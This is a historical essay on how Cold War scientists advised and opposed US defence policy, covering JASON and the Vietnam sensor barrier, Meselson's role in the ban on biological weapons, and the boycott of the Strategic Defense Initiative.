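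Drell and Goldberger had also signed the satellite report, a year after contradicting Foster before the Senate. So three scientists who had publicly embarrassed the administration still had their clearances and helped settle one of the most important intelligence decisions of the decade. They had opposed the administration on particular projects but had not refused defence work in general. The satellite decision also caused no public dispute, and they were advising Kissinger on how to get something he wanted.

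Garwin credited much of his independence to his employer, IBM. When he joined in 1952, the company agreed that he could spend a third of his time advising the government, and he told it about the work only in general terms. This meant he needed no government salary. He also worked for so many agencies that no single official could cut him off, and if one project stalled, he moved to another. He was very hard to replace as well. His former division head at Los Alamos had warned IBM that it would regret hiring him but would regret not hiring him even more.

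DuBridge, who had publicly defended a project that his own review panel had rejected, left the White House in 1970 after other officials stopped seeking his advice. Garwin fared better despite his dissent, but his case is a poor guide to what would happen to an ordinary consultant with one sponsor and no famous inventions. Even Garwin made enemies, including Lew Allen, an Air Force general who had known him since the 1950s and who wrote critically about him and the satellite panel in 1974.

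By 1996 Allen had changed his mind. When the intelligence agencies gave Garwin an award that year, partly for the satellite work, Allen praised his "irreverence, undaunted determination, and a history of being right". Garwin had spent much of the 1980s attacking President Reagan's plans for missile defence, yet he chaired the State Department's arms control advisory board from 1993 until a new administration dismissed it in 2001. In 1998 he also served on a commission Congress set up to assess the threat from foreign missiles.

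## The Vietnam War and the ban on biological weapons, 1966 to 1975

Garwin, Drell and Goldberger belonged to JASON, the group of academic scientists that studied classified questions for the Pentagon. In 1966 some of its members tried to use their access to end the bombing of North Vietnam. Their work gave the Pentagon a new weapons system but did not stop the bombing. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government's arms control agency, had much more success three years later, when Nixon gave up biological weapons.

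### What JASON was

A few young physicists, including Goldberger, set up JASON around 1960 so that professors could do secret defence work without leaving their universities. The Pentagon paid for it through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation. JASON's members had clearances, worked together for several weeks each summer, picked their own recruits and could turn down any study they disliked. A member could therefore refuse to work on Vietnam and still advise on missiles. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, counted more than forty JASON publications from 1965 and 1966, of which six clearly concerned the war and most were about nuclear weapons and missile defence.

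### The electronic barrier

American aircraft began bombing North Vietnam regularly in March 1965, to stop it from sending soldiers and supplies south and to push it into negotiating. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, had campaigned for Johnson in 1964 and was alarmed. In January 1966 he wrote to urge the president to scale down the war, and got a curt reply from McGeorge Bundy. He and other Harvard and MIT professors then offered the Pentagon a summer study of technical alternatives. JASON was planning similar work, and the two groups joined.

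Some of them doubted they should be helping at all. George Rathjens, who ran a weapons evaluation division at the Institute for Defense Analyses, told Kistiakowsky that the bombing had nearly made him resign. He had stayed because he thought he might have more influence inside, but he wondered whether this was "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing". Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same about Vietnam and knew of no better alternative.

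In its first report, in August 1966, the group concluded that the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South at the current level. The country had little industry to destroy, its people quickly repaired the roads, and Soviet and Chinese aid made up for the damage.

As an alternative, a second report, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966), proposed that aircraft scatter microphones and aspirin-sized mines along the trails through Laos. The mines would do little except make a noise underfoot. When the microphones picked something up, other aircraft would attack the spot with cluster bombs, each holding about 600 bomblets full of steel pellets. Aircraft would also drop "Gravel" mines, which could blow off a foot, over a strip of perhaps 500 square kilometres, at 50,000 per square kilometre. They would replace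 these mines every thirty days, which meant dropping 20 million or more a month. Garwin later explained that the barrier was supposed to be so dangerous that nobody would try to cross it, so nobody would be hurt.

The scientists expected air strikes to destroy about 30 per cent of the moving targets, and assumed that North Vietnam would not keep accepting those losses. Their estimate left out countermeasures, although they had listed several, such as decoys and moving the microphones. Robert Ginsburgh, a member of the National Security Council's staff, rightly complained that they had judged their own barrier much more leniently than they had judged the bombing.

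Before Kistiakowsky agreed to advise on building the barrier, he asked McNamara whether it would be used to reduce the war. McNamara assured him that if it worked, he would try to get the bombing stopped. He seems to have meant it, since that October, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he proposed a barrier costing about $1 billion and recommended holding the bombing at its existing level. The generals had not agreed to give up the bombing in exchange for a barrier. General Wheeler had advised against a barrier in April, and by the autumn, in *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, he would say only that it might shorten the war and was worth trying out. William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, suspected that some people wanted the barrier so that the bombing could stop, and he called the idea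 "completely unrealistic thinking".

The Pentagon began operating parts of the system in Laos at the end of 1967. A review the next spring found that aircrews never investigated almost half of the targets the sensors reported, and that destroying or damaging each vehicle cost more than $55,000. The weight of bombs dropped on North Vietnam had risen from 63,000 tons in 1965 to 226,000 tons in 1967. When Kistiakowsky pressed him, McNamara answered that the policy could not change until the barrier had proved effective, and asked for another study of the bombing. The scientists wrote four volumes and reached the same conclusion as before.

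Their access did change McNamara's mind. Senate investigators later judged that the 1966 bombing report had a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on him. But Johnson made the final decisions, and he had lost confidence in McNamara by November 1967, when McNamara learned that he would be leaving for the World Bank.

Johnson got the same advice in 1968 from his own science committee, which reported that more bombing of the North would achieve little and added six technical suggestions, including work on laser-guided bombs. Wheeler accepted the suggestions and rejected the argument. Johnson remarked that he didn't basically regard bombing as a matter of science. He had a point, because whether Hanoi would give in was a political question on which the scientists had no special expertise. Still, the arrangement let officials use the advice that helped them fight the war while ignoring the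 advice that questioned it.

Johnson stopped bombing most of the North in March 1968 and the rest in November, after the Communists' Tet offensive had shaken public support for the war. Many of the aircraft moved to Laos, where the scientists' sensors, which were meant to replace bombing, helped them find trucks to bomb. The Army also used the sensors in the ground war in South Vietnam.

### The study of nuclear weapons

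Freeman Dyson, a Princeton physicist and JASON member, refused to work on the barrier. He generally preferred defensive weapons, but thought a defensive strategy could not make a wrong war right. In 1966, he heard a senior official suggest it might be a good idea to "throw in a nuke now and then" to keep the other side guessing. Dyson later told an interviewer for Web of Stories that the suggestion came from General Maxwell Taylor, and that he didn't know whether Taylor was serious. He and three colleagues decided to write a study of what would happen if anyone tried it.

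*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, by Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues, considered only military and political consequences. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later explained that moral arguments would have made officers doubt the group's impartiality. He also admitted that he would not have helped write the study if he hadn't expected it to come out against nuclear weapons. He said they had done the analysis honestly, but a reader in the Pentagon would have wanted to know about that expectation.

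The military case against using nuclear weapons was good all the same. American forces had plenty of firepower but lacked targets, because small groups of soldiers in a jungle are hard to find and soon move. A nuclear explosion could block a trail with fallen trees, but only until somebody cleared them. American bases were much easier to hit because they were large and fixed. If the Soviet Union gave the other side about a hundred weapons, each somewhat smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, a coordinated attack on 70 targets would leave the American force "essentially annihilated". The four concluded that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

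There is little evidence that the study mattered. Dyson wrote that he and his colleagues handed it to the Pentagon and never heard of it again. Seymour Deitchman, a physicist who worked on the summer studies, remembered that McNamara was briefed on this study's conclusions, but McNamara couldn't recall this in 2002. Most historians think that Johnson and McNamara were firmly against using nuclear weapons anyway. In early 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, Westmoreland set up a small group to look at nuclear options, and Washington soon told him to drop it. Nobody has connected that order to JASON. The study might have helped if Johnson had ever been tempted to use nuclear weapons, which is all that Dyson claimed for it.

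### Kistiakowsky's withdrawal

In December 1967 Kistiakowsky told McNamara that it was "intellectually unacceptable" to continue a project that would tend to expand the war. He announced his resignation to the barrier's advisory committee on 13 January 1968. Fredrik Zachariasen, a Caltech physicist on the committee, recalled that most members had been ready to resign together the previous autumn, but Kistiakowsky wanted each to follow his own conscience. After he left, most decided to wait. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election, and the remaining members took this as a reason to stay.

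Kistiakowsky hoped to advise a presidential candidate, so he sent a carefully worded letter to about a hundred colleagues instead of publishing it. He got roughly seventy letters of support, many explaining why the writers were not leaving too, and one angry denunciation. Wolfgang Panofsky, who would testify against missile defence the next year, wondered whether he could be more helpful "outside or inside the present system" and feared that neither looked promising. The press had the story by March, but The Harvard Crimson's *Kistiakowsky Resigns as Pentagon Advisor* reported that he refused to connect his anti-war statements with his resignation. His refusal made the resignation a weaker protest than it could have been.

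He suffered no obvious punishment. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1968), he broke only with the military and remained a member-at-large of the president's science committee. His departure did not slow the barrier. The Pentagon had already hired engineers from defence companies and from MITRE, a non-profit contractor, and one of them later said of the work, "as an engineer it is what you dream about". People who liked the work were replacing academic scientists who disliked the war. At JASON, three members had resigned by January 1968 and others had stopped taking part, so its leaders looked for "bright applied types" to recruit.

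A joint resignation might have drawn more attention, but it probably would not have stopped the project, which by then had its own money and staff. Kistiakowsky had more effect after he left, when he helped turn senators against missile defence. He told Langer that scientists had once fought the military's proposals entirely in secret and were now debating them in public.

### The stoppage at MIT and the protests against JASON

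Younger scientists thought the advisers had been too polite. In the winter of 1968–69, students at MIT planned a strike against war research. Fifty senior professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its ability to make "wise and humane decisions" (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Founding Document*, 1968). Some of those involved found the word "strike" too confrontational, so the plan became a one-day research stoppage on 4 March 1969, according to Inside Higher Ed. The university endorsed a day of discussion. According to a historical essay in Bunk, this took away most of the protest's force. Other professors supported the discussion but objected in a *Public Statement* to stopping research.

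The stoppage changed no policy in Vietnam, but the Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of it. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who had worked on JASON's barrier report, helped found the group. Further demonstrations led MIT to give up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The laboratory became an independent company in 1973 and kept designing the systems.

JASON had worked almost unnoticed until 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that described the barrier study. In April 1972 anti-war professors and students occupied Columbia University's physics building, as the protesters recounted in Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation*. That summer, French physicists interrupted Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the barrier, at the Collège de France in Paris. In Rome, demonstrators demanded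 that Drell denounce the war. According to Physics Today (1972), Drell refused but talked for ten minutes about JASON and advising governments, and the demonstrators then let him give his seminar. Some of the protesters had collected evidence of the bombing in Indochina for an unofficial war crimes tribunal, according to Ienna and Turchetti's *JASON in Europe*.

JASON's reports were secret, so the protesters could not easily tell who had done what. But its list of titles was public, and people in France and Italy who saw Dyson's name on a study of nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia assumed the worst. In Trieste that September, 300 people denounced five JASON physicists as war criminals. One of the five was Weinberg, who had stayed away from the barrier and had helped to write the case against nuclear weapons. An adviser who objects in secret can't use the objection as a defence later. The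 critics also criticised members who said they worked only on arms control. In a 1973 letter to Physics Today, they contrasted these members with John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner, who openly supported the war and were, in the critics' view, at least consistent. JASON outlasted the protests, and the Pentagon kept it under contract until 2019.

### Meselson and biological weapons

The war also made people look harder at chemical and biological weapons. American forces were spraying herbicides on forests and crops and using tear gas to drive people out of tunnels. In 1965 Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, had advised against a stronger tear gas called CS, and McNamara had countered with Army experts who disagreed.

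Meselson had begun consulting for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. He has often recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological warfare centre in Maryland, and asking why the country wanted such weapons. An officer told him that they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason not to develop them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and a cheap way of killing on the same scale would mainly help countries without them.

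He also argued publicly. In September 1966 he and 21 other scientists, seven of them Nobel laureates, asked Johnson to declare that America would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. They warned that using mild gases would make it harder to prevent the use of lethal ones. By the next year 5,000 scientists had signed a petition against chemical weapons in Vietnam. But members of the American Society for Microbiology voted 600 to 34 to go on advising Fort Detrick. Johnson's officials quietly cut back the spraying, partly because an attempt to burn down a forest had failed, but did not change the weapons policy.

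In 1969 Kissinger, who had taught at Harvard with Meselson, became Nixon's national security adviser. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that the two discussed the subject after running into each other at an airport. Meselson then wrote him private papers, including a 13-page one in September on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, which the United States had signed but never ratified. Other scientists wrote to Kissinger too. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, sent a "Dear Henry" letter reporting on a meeting of 29 experts. A panel of the president's science committee also advised giving up biological weapons.

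Pressure was growing outside the White House. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Congress was holding hearings, and people along the rail routes objected to Army plans to ship old gas weapons to the coast and dump them at sea.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defence. He also promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, and to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He had not yet decided whether to give up toxins, non-living poisons such as botulinum that bacteria produce, and the Army wanted to keep them. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger another paper, *What Policy for Toxins?*, which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists with the official documents. A toxin programme would have needed much the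 same factories as a germ programme, so other countries would have had good reason to doubt Nixon's promise. In February Nixon renounced toxins as well.

Britain had already drafted a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union had insisted that any ban cover chemical weapons as well, but in 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

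### How much Meselson's access mattered

Nixon might well have renounced biological weapons without Meselson. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* shows that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review in the spring of 1969, months before Meselson's September paper. Nixon also stood to gain from announcing a real act of disarmament during an unpopular war. The National Security Archive notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so the memoirs don't show who persuaded them.

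The case for Meselson's influence is stronger on toxins, where the Army was resisting a ban and he made a specific argument shortly before Nixon decided. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the toxin decision to "one man", but this is an overstatement because other officials also wanted a complete ban. It seems likely that the United States would have cut back its biological programme without Meselson, and that he helped to make the renunciation complete.

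The military's willingness to give up a weapon mattered at least as much as who was asking. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread beyond the target, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need of them. But commanders in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides every week. The 1966 letter and the petition had been mainly about those two, yet Nixon left them out of his November promise. The same scientists, with the same access and public support, succeeded at first only with the weapons the military could do without. The White House announced an end to herbicide spraying only in December 1970, after tests had linked one of the chemicals to birth defects in animals and Meselson had led a scientific team to Vietnam. The Senate approved the Geneva Protocol in December 1974, and the following April Ford gave up the first use of herbicides and tear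 gas in war, with some exceptions.

Meselson organised a petition against the president's conduct of the war and kept his consultancy, so he never had to choose between dissenting in public and dissenting from inside. Kistiakowsky's group had asked Johnson to abandon the central part of his strategy. The barrier it proposed was secret, and nobody outside the government was campaigning for it.

The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated. Soon after signing, it expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and for years Meselson thought they might be telling the truth. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military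 was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city and showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

American restraint had therefore failed to set an example for Moscow, as Sakharov thought it would have with the hydrogen bomb. This is a serious criticism of the treaty and of Meselson's judgement about Sverdlovsk, but a weaker one of Nixon's decision, which did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs on the United States, "we'll nuke 'em".

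## The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced on television that the United States would look for a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight, and asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, though most people called it Star Wars. By May 1986 about 6,500 professors and graduate students had promised not to take its money. Few of them had worked for it, so they gave up little, and the Pentagon easily found other researchers. Congress never paid for the programme Reagan wanted, but it had started cutting his budget requests before the boycott began.

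### A shield in space

A long-range missile is easiest to see and hit in its first few minutes, while its engines are burning. The missile then releases a small vehicle called a bus, which sends about ten warheads on separate paths and may scatter decoys among them. The warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes before they re-enter the atmosphere, where a defender may have only 40 seconds to stop them. The missile defences of the 1960s attacked warheads late in flight and could not reliably tell them from decoys. Reagan's planners wanted to attack at every stage, especially the first, when one hit would destroy a missile and all its warheads.

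The weapons had to be in orbit to reach a rising missile in time. They might be small rockets that collided with the target, or lasers and particle beams. In *Summer Study 1985*, the Eastport Study Group (1985), a panel of computing specialists that advised the programme, assumed that each satellite could shoot about 2,000 kilometres, far enough to cover 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only 2.5 per cent of the satellites could fire at them as they rose. If the launches were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, about 10 per cent could. The United States would therefore need between ten and forty satellites in orbit for every one it could use at the start of an attack.

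Reagan set the goal before the Pentagon had studied how to reach it. He ordered studies of the technology and the strategy when he announced the programme, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a history by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set up an office to run the programme in April 1984. Nixon had abolished the committee of outside scientists that checked such ideas for Eisenhower, and nothing had replaced it. Kogut complained in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that SDI originated in the inner circle of the Reagan White House.

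The administration replied that SDI was only research, meant to help a future president and Congress decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. A president doesn't need scientists' permission to pursue research. Reagan also had a serious moral point, since the existing policy kept the peace by threatening to kill millions of Soviet civilians. The Soviet Union had a missile defence around Moscow and was also studying lasers. Even an imperfect American defence might help, because Soviet planners could not be sure which of their warheads would get through.

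### The software that nobody could test

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, joined the Pentagon's panel on SDI computing in May 1985 and resigned in June. He was willing to do defence work. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he recalled reviewing a new Navy computer in 1971 and finding the design "incredibly inept". He and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory took several years to persuade senior officers that the computer was a waste of money, a clear success for dissent from inside. From 1978 he led a project to rewrite the software that guided a fighter jet and aimed its weapons. He had a security clearance, and the SDI panel paid its members $1,000 a day.

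Parnas argued that nobody could trust the software for a missile defence. Every large program contains mistakes, and programmers find many of them only when people use it in real conditions. They then repair it and try again. Missile defence software would have to work the first time, against Soviet missiles and decoys its programmers had never seen, in a battle too short for repairs. Only a nuclear attack could test it properly. The United States would therefore not dare give up its own missiles, he argued, and the Soviet Union, unable to assume that the system would fail, would build more missiles.

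Parnas's resignation got wide press coverage in the United States, Canada and Europe. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to have quit. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the paper he wasn't convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible. Others thought Parnas had given up too early on problems the panel existed to solve. In December Parnas made his case to a Senate subcommittee. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, told the senators that he saw no reason why existing methods couldn't produce the software.

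The panel Parnas had left published its report that month under the name Eastport. It thanked him and conceded that nobody could run a full-scale test short of a war. But it concluded that engineers could develop the technology the software needed over the next several years, provided they changed the design of the whole system. The contractors had designed the sensors and weapons first, expected the battle software to account for less than 5 per cent of the cost, and given only "lip service" to the software's structure. The panel wanted loosely connected groups of satellites that could fight without much central control. Tight coordination, such as preventing two satellites from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent.

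If the groups worked independently, engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform. Eastport compared this with testing ordinary missiles. If 16 of 20 test shots land on target, the Air Force can expect about four-fifths of its missiles to do so in a war, because a fault in one missile doesn't usually cause a fault in another.

The comparison is weaker for satellites that all run the same program. If the programmers had guessed wrong about what a Soviet decoy looked like, every satellite would make the same mistake. But Eastport was arguing for a more modest system than the one Parnas attacked. Its members did not expect the first satellites to provide a near-perfect defence, and thought that making Moscow uncertain would be useful enough. Parnas was probably right about the shield Reagan had promised, and Eastport may have been right about a cheaper system that only had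 to work fairly well.

Parnas may have helped make software a more prominent concern, since the SDI office accepted Eastport's view that controlling the battle was the programme's hardest task. In 1990 the office replaced its large orbiting weapon carriers with Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that could each find and attack a missile alone. Eastport had recommended something similar, but officials told GAO that they made the change to address concerns about cost and Soviet attacks on the satellites. Testing remained a problem, and in 1990 GAO warned that the programme would not run integrated tests before the president was due to decide on deployment.

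### The pledge

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began the boycott at Cornell in May 1985. The central promise of their petition, as printed in Physics Today, was "we pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The petition called this a step towards halting the programme and urged others to join. Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar campaign at the University of Illinois, and the two groups combined.

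David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, said the boycotters objected to taking money even for harmless basic research because Congress would see every application as another scientist's endorsement of Reagan's "dangerous fantasy", whatever disclaimers came with it. Some Cornell campaigners first wanted the university to ban SDI research. According to Cornell's vice-president for research, they dropped the idea because choosing research on political grounds would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. *Discursive Choices*, a scholarly study of the boycott, concludes that the organisers challenged military research at universities while remaining in line with existing institutions.

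By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed the petition, according to Physics Today. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates. It was probably the largest organised refusal of military work by American scientists up to that time.

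The Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that the SDI office had received about 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them. James Ionson, who ran the office's science programme, said that most signatories worked in fields SDI didn't need and that the pledge would have no impact. He had an interest in saying so, but Gronlund admitted that plenty of people were still willing to do the work. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineers had expressed interest in SDI contracts.

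The programme depended on universities much less than the boycotters' fame suggested. According to GAO, innovative science (Ionson's part of the programme) and management together received about $500 million through 1993. That was less than 2 per cent of the SDI office's money. Most of the rest went to companies and government laboratories, so the large contracts would have gone ahead even if every physics department in the country had refused.

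### What physicists thought

The pledge was a stronger statement than most physicists would have made. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned against SDI, hired a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's membership list. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported the results:

| Question | For or agree | Against or disagree |
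|---|---|---|
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| The Soviets could develop effective countermeasures | 83% | 11% |

About half of the physicists approved of Reagan's general performance, so hostility to him doesn't explain the answers. Two-thirds thought SDI was unlikely to protect the whole population. But more than three-quarters supported basic research, the very work that the signatories had promised not to do. The poll was therefore better evidence against deployment than the petition, because a random sample includes people who would never sign anything. (A slight majority of the general public liked the idea of SDI, and in a November 1985 survey 58 per cent thought it could work.)

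Scientists in industry and government laboratories protested instead through an *Open Letter to Congress*, sponsored by Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Labs and about a dozen others, which asked for SDI to be kept to "exploratory research". They complained that officials were giving a false impression of almost unanimous scientific support. The letter contained no promise to refuse money, because laboratory staff rarely control where their funds come from, and for some of them a pledge might have meant resigning. SDI also had organised support from a group of about 90 scientists, including Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and the physicist John Wheeler.

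Some opponents of SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged scientists not to press colleagues over which sponsors to accept. He thought academics, who constantly judge one another's work, would damage universities if they began judging one another's causes as well.

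This worry was fair for a department where most professors had signed and a graduate student needed their references. It was a weaker criticism of the professors' own choices, since academic freedom includes declining a grant. The government also applied pressure. At his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's new research chief, said he wasn't keen to see Pentagon money go to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". A physicist with an unrelated Navy grant could reasonably have taken that as a threat.

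### The physicists' study of 1987

The American Physical Society had begun work on a technical study well before the boycott. Its council approved the idea in November 1983, and Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, encouraged it, hoping that an independent study would unite scientists behind the president's aims. The study's leaders were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The study group included scientists from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory and the US Military Academy, and the government gave it classified information.

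In *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues examined only lasers and particle beams. They found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Chemical lasers, the closest to what a weapon required, had passed 200 kilowatts but needed at least a hundred times more power. Excimer lasers, which produce pulses of ultraviolet light, had reached about 10 kilojoules a pulse and needed 100 megajoules, ten thousand times more. They estimated that even in the best circumstances the country needed "a decade or more of intensive research" just to make an informed decision about such weapons. They also doubted that expensive satellites would survive an attack.

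The group's access delayed its report. On 25 September 1986 it sent the SDI office a version it considered unclassified. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, officials replied in December that about half of it was classified. The members went through the report with officials paragraph by paragraph, replacing secret figures with published ones or their own calculations. In March 1987 the office returned a censored version, which the group rejected, and Patel negotiated to restore some of the cuts. The society released the report on 23 April, almost seven months after submitting it. In the meantime, Reagan had approved the outline of a first phase of deployment.

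The programme's supporters couldn't dismiss these authors as they had dismissed the boycotters. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote a more optimistic 70-page paper and then argued with Bloembergen and Patel in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, accused the group in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* of failing to justify its estimate of a decade. The criticism had some force, because such forecasts are always partly judgement, but it did little to counter the group's finding of a ten-thousandfold shortfall.

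The report probably influenced the debate more than the pledge did, though its effect on spending is hard to show. Annual funding for directed-energy weapons peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988, the first budget after the report, and fell to $162 million by 1993, according to GAO. But the shift towards rockets had already begun. Hale (1987), an official at the Congressional Budget Office, told a House committee a month before the report that rockets' share of SDI's weapons money had risen from 38 per cent in 1984 to 46 per cent. The administration wanted something it could deploy, and rockets would be ready sooner. The physicists' report strengthened the case against relying on lasers in the near term, but it didn't cover the rockets that the first phase would use.

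### What Congress paid

Every year, Congress gave SDI less than the president asked for. The table covers the Pentagon's part of the programme in rounded billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 1990 | 5.6 (Bush later asked for 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
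| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Congress first cut the SDI budget request in 1984, by 21 per cent, a year before Wright and Gronlund wrote their petition. SDI's budget nearly doubled while the boycott was gathering signatures. Congress then refused about a third of the request in both the year before the physicists' report and the year after it. Neither the boycott nor the report produced a visible change in the budget trend.

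Conahan (1991), in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the gap came from disagreements over policy, the programme's goals and whether the country could afford it. The federal deficit was large, and opponents in 1985 pointed out that SDI had spent only 2.5 per cent of its money for that year in five months. Technical doubts mattered too. In 1987 The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* said many members of Congress were aware of the programme's "declining technical credibility". The boycott must have contributed to that awareness, along with Parnas, the poll and the physicists' report, but nobody can measure how much.

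The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a firmer obstacle. It banned the testing and deployment of missile defences in space, but in 1985 the administration adopted a looser reading that would have allowed some tests. Many senators objected, and from 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading. The scientists who had fought missile defence in 1969 had helped bring about the treaty, so they may have done more to restrain SDI than those who boycotted it.

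The Reagan White House had a strong argument that SDI helped arms control, calling it a main reason for the Soviets to negotiate deep cuts in their missiles. But at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan refused the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI to the laboratory, and they left without an agreement. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued in Moscow that SDI would never work against a serious attack and that the Soviet Union should stop making treaties depend on limits to it. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing them that December. Other Soviet scientists had given similar advice, so Sakharov does not deserve all the credit.

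By then the programme's goal had shrunk. The first phase, which the Pentagon moved into development in September 1987, would have disrupted a Soviet first strike but not protected the whole population. Officials cut its estimated cost from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989 by redesigning it, reducing quantities and changing the way they calculated costs. In January 1991, with the Soviet threat receding, President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's task to stopping accidental launches and limited attacks. That December, the month the Soviet Union dissolved, Congress ruled out space weapons in the first system.

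In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. The government had spent $30.4 billion without deploying any part of Reagan's shield. But Aspin continued missile defense work. He asked for $3.8 billion for the next year, the same amount Congress had just provided, and gave priority to protecting troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and began putting interceptors in Alaska in 2004. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national shield with interceptors in space.

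### What the signatories gave up

Most signatories were professors and students without clearances or posts advising on SDI, so they had no access to lose, and many would never have applied for the grants they gave up. People with access, in the laboratories and companies, wrote a letter instead because they could have lost their jobs for signing a pledge. The boycott therefore provides little evidence about what happens to insiders who refuse.

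Hicks's remark is the best evidence that the Pentagon considered punishing critics, but Physics Today's reports of the boycott name nobody who lost a grant or a clearance for signing. The campaign did strain relations between physicists and the programme. When the American Physical Society held sessions on SDI in April 1986, two SDI officials failed to appear for an evening panel attended by 300 to 400 people. A colleague of theirs said it had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". Wright and Gronlund later made careers as arms control analysts at the Union of Concerned Scientists, where they continued to criticise missile defence.

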